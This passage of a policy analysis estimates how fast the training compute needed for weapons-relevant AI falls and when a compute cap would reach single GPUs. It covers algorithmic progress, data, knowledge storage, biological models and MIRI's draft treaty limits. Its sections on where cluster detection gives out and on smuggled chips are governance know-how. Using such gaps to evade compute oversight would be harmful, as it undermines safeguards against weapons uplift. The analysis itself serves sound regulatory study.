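That date has passed, but knowing which models now score 65 is not enough to check the forecasts. Scher expected Artificial Analysis to change the mix of tests over time, and scoring 65 on a harder mix takes a more capable model. A fair check would require running the 2025 version of the index on small models from 2026 and estimating the training compute of each, which developers do not always publish.

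Even without a result, Shah's interval shows that the critic in this exchange also considered the old standard rate, a 3-fold fall, unlikely, at least on this index. That rate would have left the minimum compute at about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above the top of the interval. Shah did expect the index to exaggerate the real rate of catch-up.

### Bad data and flattering tests

Both methods depend on compute figures that outsiders have to guess. Errors matter most when a researcher fits a trend to the models that used the least compute, because a model whose compute is underestimated will wrongly look efficient and set the trend. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200-fold a year, which Scher traced to a couple of faulty database entries. Scher also left out OpenAI's o1 for lack of a good compute estimate, though it probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute.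 Including it would have made the trend line for that level less steep.

Test scores can rise faster than ability does, because developers tune newer models to popular tests and test questions leak into training data. Shah gave these as reasons to think that Scher's numbers are too high. Ho and colleagues looked for the effect by comparing recent tests whose results a major developer had published with recent tests that no major developer had reported. Models came out 0.12 capability units higher on the first group. Frontier models gain about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals a couple of months of progress, and it was not statistically significant. An effect this size could not turn a 3-fold rate into a 16-fold one, although it might be larger among the small models that determine the required compute.

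Reasoning models can reach a given score with less training because they use extra compute each time they answer. Shah counts this as a distortion, because the compute has only moved from training to answering. But the reduction matters for a cap on training compute, since someone who wants a weapon can train a small model under the cap and let it think for hours. Scher similarly points out that running a model usually costs little compared with what a determined attacker can spend.

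A more basic criticism applies to nearly every estimate that relies on existing models instead of experiments. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that the 2024 study assumes all developers have equally good methods in any given year. In fact, some developers have better methods than others, and they decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are.

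If a developer with excellent methods can lead the field with a modest amount of data, and so uses no more, the equation understates the effect of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the equation overstates the effect of data and underestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true gain of 45% a year could be estimated as 93% under the first pattern or 16.5% under the second.

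Whitfill suspects that the 2024 estimate is too high. The estimate depends on β, the exponent that governs how quickly the loss falls as data grows. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 fit implies about 0.04. Because the estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, it could be nine times too large. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would turn 2.7-fold a year into about 12% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

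The 2025 paper avoids part of this problem by estimating k within families of models that share a training recipe, but it must therefore rely on those twelve models. The problem affects Scher's lines less, because they compare models at the same level of capability and don't require an estimate of how much compute improves capability.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most components saved less than 2-fold. All the tested improvements together saved 7.9-fold compared with the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7-fold,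 so the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for better data and other untested improvements brought the total to about 76-fold, roughly 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain.

Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that some inventions save more compute in larger training runs. In the revised paper, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is 7.9-fold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one, slightly more than in the first version. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of typical notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. A 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text, which also matters more in large runs, contributes another 3.7-fold gain. Altogether, they can account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year.

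This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards. The result is also sensitive to the slope measured for the LSTM. If it holds, the gain from switching to transformers grows with scale, so frontier models become a little more efficient each time developers train a bigger one, even if nobody invents anything. At a fixed level of capability, the switch gives only a one-time saving. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a single series of ever larger transformers, which becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs but does not improve when measured against an ordinary transformer.

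The weapons-relevant models of 2025 and 2026 all came long after the switch to transformers, so a regulator cannot expect that switch to lower the required compute again. Further reductions have to come from improvements developers have found since the switch or will find later.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026), who acknowledges having no experience training language models, estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than 10-fold, about 30% a year, excluding the transformer and the 2022 correction. On this view, the 8-month halving time in the 2024 study is largely an artefact, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew as developers scaled up and the fitted equation counted that growth as new progress.

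One commenter objected that the equation should be able to separate the two, though with noisy results, because the data include models of different sizes from the same year. Another listed about fifteen inventions that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including a training method called Muon, which alone gives a gain of about 2-fold. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3-fold to 5-fold up to 10-fold after comments like these. A member of Gundlach's team added that the study covers only the years up to mid-2023, so it leaves out Muon and the training of reasoning models by design.

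Byrnes's 30% and Scher's 20-fold estimates differ mainly because they count different things. Byrnes puts better data, distillation and reasoning training in separate categories but agrees that they matter. A cap has to account for all of them, since any of them can let a smaller training run reach weapons-relevant capability.

Byrnes has offered a rough guess at how the 600-fold cost saving in Karpathy's copy of GPT-2 divides up: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from software that uses chips more fully, and 8-fold from better data. Only the learning methods and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they save 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, the same as AlexNet's rate. However, inventions that help at large scale may make little difference at GPT-2's low level of capability.

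### How much comes from better data

If core methods have improved slowly while the required compute has fallen quickly, better data is the obvious candidate to explain the rest of the fall. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and says "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for gains that can't be explained by compute. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks the developers care about.

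*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) supports the same conclusion. Its experiment compared improvements in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, a recent open model, with improvements in data over the same years, and found that data accounted for most of the gain. GPT-2 learned mostly from about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, open collections such as UltraFineWeb drew on the whole internet and used a trained filter to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han nonetheless call it naive to conclude that all the work on model design mattered much less than data.

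Better data makes the catch-up rate harder to predict. Good data for writing code may not help with laboratory biology, so the rate can differ by subject, and a regulator has to check it for the subjects that matter to weapons. Data can also spread quickly, because once somebody publishes a better dataset, everyone can train on it, including people who could never have assembled it.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the rate at which required compute falls varies by subject. It examines about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 on six tests. For each test, it fits a curve to older models showing nearly the best score reached at each level of pre-training compute, then checks that curve against newer models. On four of the six tests, the old curve still described the new models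 with an error below 2%, but on mathematical reasoning the curve kept moving up.

Taken at face value, this puts the catch-up rate close to 1 on most of the tests, which is hard to reconcile with Scher's 16-fold. The results may differ partly because the two analyses look at different models. A curve through nearly the best scores ignores the few models above it, which are the ones Scher's lines run through. A cap has to work for those models too. Still, the finding suggests that ordinary developers improve much more slowly than the record-holders.

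### Choosing a working rate

In the 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and the 2025 paper, weighed most of this evidence. The published estimates, with their error ranges, run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho estimated about 10-fold, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, and joked that the answer might change from day to day.

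Different methods suggest that the required compute could fall several-fold a year, and individual comparisons support this. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a standard knowledge test, which implies a fall of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. As an objection to a rate of 10-fold a year, Ho points out that it would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different. Ho thinks better data and gains that grow with scale both help to explain such a large improvement, but is not sure that they fully account for it.

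Later work has not narrowed the range much. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* (2026) still gave it as 3-fold to 60-fold. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pooled four estimates of efficiency gains. They include the 8.4-month halving, a 9-month halving for image classifiers, and a yearly 3.2-fold fall in the cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, with the effect of cheaper chips removed. The paper treats the agreement between training and running costs as a reason for confidence. But the training figures come from data that end by 2023, and the third figure is about running models, which a training cap does not limit.

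| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Next-word prediction, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gains from known inventions, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small models | 2.1-fold | none |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 tests, distilled models left out | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, for MIRI | Cheapest models at each index score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) | 2 to 200, around Scher's own estimate of 20 |
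| Ho's essay for Epoch AI | Judgement from all the evidence, later training included | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

A regulator should give the first two rows little weight as central estimates, since they leave out most of the compute savings available to someone training a model today. Scher's median measures the right quantity but probably overstates it, because of tuned test scores and wasteful starting points. Ho's 10-fold estimate lies between these and is the most sensible one to use. A cautious regulator would also plan for 20-fold, which would lower the bottom of the December 2026 range from 2 × 10²³ to about 9 × 10²² FLOP.

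The regulator could also measure the rate better than any of these researchers can. If developers had to declare their training runs, it would have true compute figures, which would remove the worst errors from Scher's method. It could also keep one version of a test secret and unchanged, and score every new small model on it.

It could also pay to run the experiments that Whitfill recommends at a scale that Gundlach's team could not afford. These experiments train models with old and new methods on equal amounts of compute. They would still miss secret training methods, and the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found inside single companies gives some idea of how large the resulting error could be.

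## Checking whether the general rate holds for biology and chemistry

The working rate of a tenfold fall each year comes from word prediction and tests of general ability. Ho and colleagues suspect that their 38 tests lean toward mathematics and reasoning, so the rate may not hold for specialised scientific knowledge.

Small models have become better at reasoning. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion parameters, scored one point higher. But weapons uplift also depends on knowing obscure facts, and a model sixty times smaller may not be able to store as many.

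### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information models store by training them on invented biographies of up to 20 million people, each with six attributes such as a birth date and an employer. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. After enough training, this minimum was about 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and shapes.

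At that density, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Reaching it took about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Real training text is messier, and when they mixed seven parts of useless text with one part of biographies, capacity for the biographies fell 20-fold at 100 exposures.

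Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for the same limit in released models. Li argues that a small model can learn a method for solving equations and apply it to every equation, but it has to store the year a bridge opened because it can't work that out. Li wrote 1,400 questions about such facts, in seven tiers of obscurity, and tested 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to accuracy.

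The models Li compared had different training data, which could obscure the effect of size. *Neurograf v1* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing five Romanian-first language models trained on the same 131 billion tokens. On a 1,000-question quiz, accuracy rose by almost 20 points for each tenfold increase in size.

A cap depends on how the number of parameters needed for a given score changes over time. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that recall at a fixed size improved by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. In the same data, a tenfold larger model scored about 15 points higher. Together, these figures imply that the number of parameters needed for a fixed score fell about 1.3-fold a year, with an interval from a slight rise to a 1.8-fold fall. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models*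 (2025) reports that on ordinary benchmarks the number halves about every 3.5 months, or falls roughly 11-fold a year.

Li produced the first version of his paper with AI agents in about four days. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found a scoring error and flagged 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. Their corrections cut Li's size estimate for the largest closed models from around 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. But the flat trend held in every check they ran, including using a separate baseline for each developer and each model family. Li has since revised the scoring, and the figures above come from the revised paper.

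Small models do worst on specialised subjects. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real. The topics ranged from fields with millions of publications to some with fewer than 50. Among 16 models of known size, parameter count and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. In Meta's Llama family, a tenfold larger model scored about 22 points higher on a 100-point scale. Topics with ten times as many publications scored only about 8 points higher.

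### Science questions compared with pure recall

Li also collected developers' published scores on four standard tests and estimated how fast each score rose among models of the same size.

| Test | Open-weight models compared | Gain at fixed size, points per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 30 | 0.58 |
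| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |
| Li's own obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 |

GPQA scores rose 2 points a month, or 24 points a year, while SimpleQA scores barely moved. The real difference is probably smaller, because ten models are a weak sample for SimpleQA and developers tune their models to GPQA. But tuning alone seems unlikely to explain a difference this large.

Price estimates also suggest that costs fall about as fast for science questions as for other subjects. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cost of running open-weight models at a fixed GPQA score falls 3.2-fold a year, though this rate depends strongly on the score chosen. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a fixed score on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming tests fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They attribute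 about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. These are again costs of using a model, but nothing in them suggests that costs fall more slowly for graduate-level science.

### Why limited storage may not slow the fall

Storage limits the number of parameters, whereas a cap limits operations. In the formula 6 × N × D for training compute, N counts only the parameters a model uses for each token. Many large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the parameters into groups and uses only a few for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 groups, using 8.8% of its parameters at a time, lost only a factor of 1.3 in storage. In Li's data, too, the total size of such models predicted their recall better than the number of parameters in use.

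In an extreme example, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from the Russian technology company Yandex, describes a model that has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them to process each token. The main training run covered 17.5 trillion tokens and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Using all 80 billion parameters for every token would have taken about 27 times as much. A developer can switch to this design only once, though, and many already have.

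The compute needed also depends on the breadth of the knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, storing K bits takes K/2 parameters, and showing the model every fact 1,000 times takes an amount of text proportional to K. Compute is proportional to parameters times text, so it grows with K², and a body of knowledge a tenth as large needs about a hundredth of the compute. Li's questions range over museums, sports clubs and computer scientists, while the capability line concerns a small part of science. This arithmetic can't supply a value for the required compute because it ignores the language and reasoning skills that any useful adviser also needs, but it suggests that the facts alone would need relatively little.

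Developers can also choose their training data to suit one subject. Yandex's model beat the company's previous one, which had 235 billion parameters, on Russian factual questions and on medicine. It also beat a DeepSeek model with 284 billion parameters on medicine, by 63.6% to 60.7%. It scored below both on TriviaQA, a set of general English questions. Yandex wrote the medical and Russian tests itself, which probably favored its model, but the pattern fits a developer using a model's limited capacity for the facts it cares about.

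Synthetic data can have a similar effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, extracted 313 million single facts from encyclopedia articles and had a language model write short texts around them. After further training on 20 billion tokens of these texts, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 29.8% on PopQA, a test that includes many little-known subjects. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 29.2% without the extra training and 37.2% with it, so size still mattered. The small model's extra training took only about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, not counting the compute used to write the texts.

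These results help explain why Li's trend is flat. Developers gain little by teaching a model the founding years of obscure sports clubs, and one commenter on the reanalysis doubted that pre-training on the rarest knowledge is worthwhile. Someone who wanted a model to know biology would select biology data. Li's trend therefore probably understates how fast the required compute can fall for a chosen subject.

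Distillation is less promising for teaching facts, because a small student model still has to store them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews studies in which adding new facts after the main training was slow and sometimes made models invent answers. A model taught "A is B" at that stage often fails to learn that B is A. But a model with a search engine does not need to remember everything, and Yandex notes that web search makes many of its factual questions much easier. OpenAI was therefore right to include a web browser in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss.

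If reasoning and factual knowledge require different amounts of compute, the larger one determines the required compute:

R = max(R_reasoning, R_facts)

Suppose that learning facts now takes a tenth as much compute as learning to reason, and that the compute needed falls 1.3-fold a year for facts and 10-fold a year for reasoning. The two requirements would be equal after about fourteen months, and from then on the required compute would fall only 1.3-fold a year. Nobody has measured the starting ratio, and data selection and search could both make the facts requirement fall faster. A regulator should therefore treat a slowdown as possible but not plan on one.

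### Chemistry

There is much less evidence on chemistry. None of the rate estimates described so far separates chemistry from other subjects. The laboratory trial of novices and the virology test both concern biology, and Anthropic's capability thresholds group chemical and biological weapons together.

GPQA Diamond comes closest to measuring the rate for biology and chemistry. Roughly half of its questions are in chemistry and fewer than one in ten are in biology, so its fast trend is better evidence about chemistry than about biology. But most of the remaining questions are in physics, and scores on the chemistry questions could have improved more slowly than the overall score. Ho and colleagues used each test's average score because results for individual questions are often unavailable. If developers published their GPQA scores by subject, anyone could check whether the chemistry trend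 differs from the overall one.

Until then a regulator has to borrow the general rate for chemistry and say so. One asymmetry makes this less worrying. A single cap meant to block both kinds of weapon has to stay below the smaller of the two requirements:

R = min(R_biology, R_chemistry)

Even if the compute needed to train weapons-relevant AI falls slowly in chemistry, the cap must still fall as fast as biology requires. If it falls quickly in chemistry, the cap might have to come down sooner, which is the possibility worth paying to investigate.

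### Models trained on biological sequences

Some models learn mainly from sequences of DNA, RNA or protein instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict how a protein folds or to design a new one. These models take far less compute to train than chatbots do; AlphaFold, for example, took roughly 10²⁰ FLOP.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Developers had to describe their plans and their efforts to find dangerous capabilities and prevent theft, but they could still train either kind of model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

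Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, counted three publicly known models above the lower threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica, and thought the rule might apply to only one of them. Galactica, which Meta trained mostly on scientific papers, fits the definition poorly.

The largest version of ESM3, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to its developers. The same rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for xTrimoPGLM-100B, which has 100 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. For the largest version of Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, the rule gives about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens. All three took less compute to train than gpt-oss-120b.

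Halstead doubts that compute is a good measure of how dangerous biological AI tools are. Chatbots are similar enough that more compute usually makes them more capable overall, but biological tools do such different jobs that a small model built for a sensitive task could pose more risk than a huge one that predicts protein shapes. When Halstead wrote, nobody had published a risk assessment of any of these tools. They are also harder to test, because checking whether a tool can design something dangerous might require making it. Halstead proposes that governments start by regularly reviewing the published literature on what existing tools can do.

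Data may limit these models more than compute does. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) calls data a "critical bottleneck" in AI for biology, since scientists mostly collect it to answer their own questions, not to improve models. A new dataset could therefore produce a sudden advance that a catch-up rate would not predict, with no change in compute. Halstead also notes that many research groups in many countries build these tools, usually cheaply, and that most release them openly.

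A cap on language models still offers some protection here. Halstead judged that novices were unlikely to use biological tools successfully because they lack the scientific knowledge and programming skill, but expected general-purpose models to eventually run the tools for them. If so, blocking the language model also keeps many novices from using the biological tools. Experts don't need that help, and to guard against them Halstead recommends measures outside AI, above all mandatory screening of DNA orders.

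A regulator who brought back a separate line for biological sequence models would have to set it well below 10²³ FLOP for it to add much. The low end of the estimate for the novice line is 2 × 10²³ FLOP in December 2026, and if it falls tenfold a year, it will reach 10²³ in less than four months. A general cap at that level would already cover the sequence models that the 2023 order singled out.

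### Fitting biology's own rate

For general-purpose models, a regulator could measure the biology rate directly by adapting the method of Ho and colleagues, who suggest applying it to a chosen set of tests.

1. Score many models of different ages and sizes on the same biology tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the Virology Capabilities Test and parts of a research benchmark called LAB-Bench among the most common.
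2. Convert each model's average score s into a capability C = ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.
3. Plot C against the logarithm of training compute, and mark each model's release year. Epoch AI publishes a table with release dates and many of the compute figures.
4. Find the slope k and Δb, the yearly rise in the quality of methods and data, as Ho and colleagues did, following the models with the best methods at each date. The yearly fall is r = exp(Δb / k).

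On the plot, each year's models should lie along a rising line, with later lines further to the left. The horizontal distance between two lines shows how much less compute the later models need to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues assumed that the lines are parallel but lacked the data to check, so a regulator should measure the distance at the capability line, where it matters for the cap.

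The error will be large. Because ln r equals Δb / k, its relative error is the square root of the sum of the squared relative errors in Δb and k. The uncertainty in Δb is about 30%, and k differs by about 25% among the three Llama families in the general fit, so the error in ln r is about 39%. The central estimate of 6-fold a year then has a 95% interval from about 1.5-fold to 23-fold. An estimate for biology would be no more precise, because fewer models have biology scores and the compute figures are the same rough estimates.

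Some errors would bias the result in a known direction, most clearly refusals. In one of Li's harder tiers, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Since newer models refuse more often, their scores would make progress in biology look slower than it is, so the testers need versions without safeguards. SecureBio had the biological filters switched off when it tested early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model exceeded every expert score on SecureBio's written tests. This is another problem, because tests that the best models have nearly mastered can't measure how far ahead those models are.

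A regulator can reduce the error by asking only whether biology improves faster or slower than general ability. The regression is

C_biology = a + c·G + d·t

where G is a model's general capability, t its release date in years, and a, c and d are constants to fit. If d is negative, newer models know less biology than their general ability would suggest. The biology rate is then the general rate multiplied by exp(d / (c·k)). With c = 1 and k = 0.168, a lag of only 0.1 a year would turn a general rate of 10-fold into a biology rate of about 5.5-fold. Estimating d needs no compute figures, so the worst data drop out of that step, although the final conversion still depends on k.

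An interval as wide as 1.5-fold to 23-fold could rule out a biology rate of 1-fold or 50-fold, but a regulator could not use it to distinguish 5-fold from 10-fold. A result that imprecise gives the regulator no good reason to lower the cap more slowly than the general rate requires.

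## Calculating when the cap reaches ordinary hardware

With no evidence that biology moves more slowly than other subjects, a regulator has to project the cap at the general rate. The projection needs the required compute today, R, the catch-up rate, r, and a hardware level, H, which is the number of operations a given set of chips can perform in the time their owner is willing to wait. After t years the required compute is R / rᵗ, and it has fallen to H when

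t = log(R/H) / log r

This is the formula that gave the lifetime of a fixed cap, with hardware in place of the cap. The cap reaches H before the required compute does, because a regulator keeps it some margin below the required compute. A cap at a tenth of the required compute reaches H one year earlier if r = 10, and about two years earlier if r = 3.

### From chips to operations

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of MIRI's draft treaty and measures hardware in H100s. One H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but Scher and colleagues assume that a chip in training does useful work only half the time. These two adjustments cancel out, giving a working speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The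 treaty counts each 8-bit operation in full, so a developer cannot reduce its declared total by using lower-precision numbers.

An H100 running at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

The nearest consumer equivalent is the RTX 5090, Nvidia's flagship gaming card. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page lists 3,352 trillion AI operations a second, but that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and counts operations on zeros that the card skips. On 16-bit numbers the card manages about an eighth as much, or 0.42 of an H100, so one card running for a year performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. It launched at about $2,000, but in November 2026 the cheapest air-cooled versions cost at least three times the list price, or about $6,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX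 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*.

### Projecting from 10²⁵ FLOP

The table gives the years until the required compute falls to each hardware level, at five annual rates of decline: 3-fold (the old standard figure), 6-fold (which Epoch AI reports for frontier models), 10-fold (Ho's best guess), 20-fold (Scher's forecast), and 60-fold (the figure in the title of Scher's analysis).

| Required compute today | Falls to | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 10 | r = 20 | r = 60 |
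|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ (16 H100s, two years) | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²² (one H100, one year) | 5.3 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²² (one RTX 5090, one year) | 6.0 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 10²⁵ | 10²² (16 H100s, one week) | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²² (one H100, one year) | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²² (one H100, one year) | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

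Which machine counts as ordinary makes little difference. Even at the slowest rate, the cap reaches one H100 running for a year, one gaming card running for a year and 16 H100s running for a week within about a year of one another. The rate matters much more, since raising it from 3-fold to 10-fold more than halves every entry.

The starting value R matters most when r is small. A tenfold error in R moves the date by about two years at r = 3, one year at r = 10, and seven months at r = 60. The December 2026 estimate assumes a 10-fold annual fall at its low end, 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and a 3-fold annual fall at its high end, 10²⁵ FLOP, so projecting from the low end at 3-fold would be inconsistent.

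With the matching rates, the required compute falls to what one H100 can do in a year some time between autumn 2027 and spring 2032. For one RTX 5090, the range is early 2028 to the end of 2032. A cap set ten times below the required compute would reach these levels sooner. At the high end, it would fall to one H100's yearly output in early 2030. At the low end, it would be 2 × 10²² FLOP today, which is already below that output.

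### Who would come under the cap

MIRI estimates that 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, and the cost of renting chips rises roughly in proportion to the number of operations. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore bar only training runs that cost more than about ten million dollars, the kind large developers run.

In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap at that level would have prevented the training of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. It would also have prevented the Arc Institute from training the largest version of its DNA model, Evo 2, unless the regulator had exempted biology, the field where it would least want to grant an exemption.

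A cap of 10²³ FLOP would bar runs costing more than about $100,000. It would have stopped Yandex's AliceAI model, whose main training run took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and it would start to limit well-funded university groups and young companies. A cap of 10²² FLOP would bar runs costing more than about $10,000, an amount that a small laboratory or a determined individual can afford. Someone with one RTX 5090 could exceed that cap by training continuously for a little over nine months.

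Even at that level, much amateur work would stay legal. Karpathy's copy of GPT-2 was trained on eight chips for three hours, which took roughly 10²⁰ FLOP if those chips ran at the speed of an H100. The cap would have to fall another hundredfold to forbid that run.

As the cap fell, the duty to declare training runs would apply to people at home long before the ban did. MIRI's draft sets the monitored threshold at 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the cap, which is high enough that hobbyists will not cross it by accident. But if the cap fell to 10²² and the ratio stayed the same, declarations would begin at 10²⁰, which an RTX 5090 performs in under three days. A regulator could set the threshold closer to the cap, but would then see less of what happens just below the cap.

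### Where detection gives out

The draft treaty would ban any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside declared and inspected buildings. It also counts memory, so that nobody can evade the limit with many slow chips that have a lot of it. About 38 RTX 5090s would exceed the limit on speed, and 41 would exceed it on memory. At today's prices, 38 of them cost about $230,000. Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly because very few individuals own that much hardware.

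They also give deadlines for finding clusters after a treaty takes effect, starting with the largest. The table compares each deadline with the time a hidden cluster of that size would need to reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and to reach 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the low end of the estimate for the novice line.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Deadline for finding it | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
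|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 day | 1.2 days | 6 hours |
| 1,000 | 10 days | 12 days | 2 days |
| 100 | 100 days | 117 days | 23 days |
| 16 | 2 years | 2 years | 5 months |
| 1 | never | 32 years | 6 years |

Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a run at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the timetable just about works at that level. If the required compute were five times lower, every cluster in the table could finish before inspectors were due to find it. This problem arises mainly when the treaty begins, because inspectors would afterwards track new chips from the factory. But each further fall in the required compute would let a cluster that inspectors have missed finish sooner.

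Smaller clusters are also harder to detect. Satellites can spot buildings with more than 10,000 H100s by their size, heat and electrical substations. Scher and colleagues are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. At 16 chips, they rely mostly on compulsory reporting, paying owners to hand chips over, sting operations and watching the black market. They list no useful method for finding a single H100, which draws 700 watts, a level they liken to the consumption of an average American home.

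Smuggling makes the small clusters more worrying. Scher and colleagues think between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably entered China illegally. Even 100,000 would be enough for about 6,000 clusters of 16 chips.

They would also let the treaty's technical body lower the 16-chip limit, for instance to eight. To keep pace with better training methods, the limit would have to fall by a factor of r, the catch-up rate, every year, as the cap would. It would drop from 16 chips to one in two and a half years at r = 3, and in fourteen months at r = 10. Even this schedule assumes that 16 is the right limit now. Sixteen chips currently need two years to reach MIRI's cap. For a run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP to take as long, the limit would already have to be about three chips.

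This is the basis of MIRI's argument about home computers. Scher and colleagues write that if the trend continues, widespread consumer computers "would eventually become dangerous", and watching data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think doing so would be wrong even if possible, so they conclude that governments must restrict the research that lowers the requirement (see *Slowing the fall by restricting research on algorithms*). They used the old rate of 3-fold a year and had superintelligence in mind, which presumably takes far more compute than coaching a novice, so home computers could reach the level that matters for a weapons cap in a couple of years.

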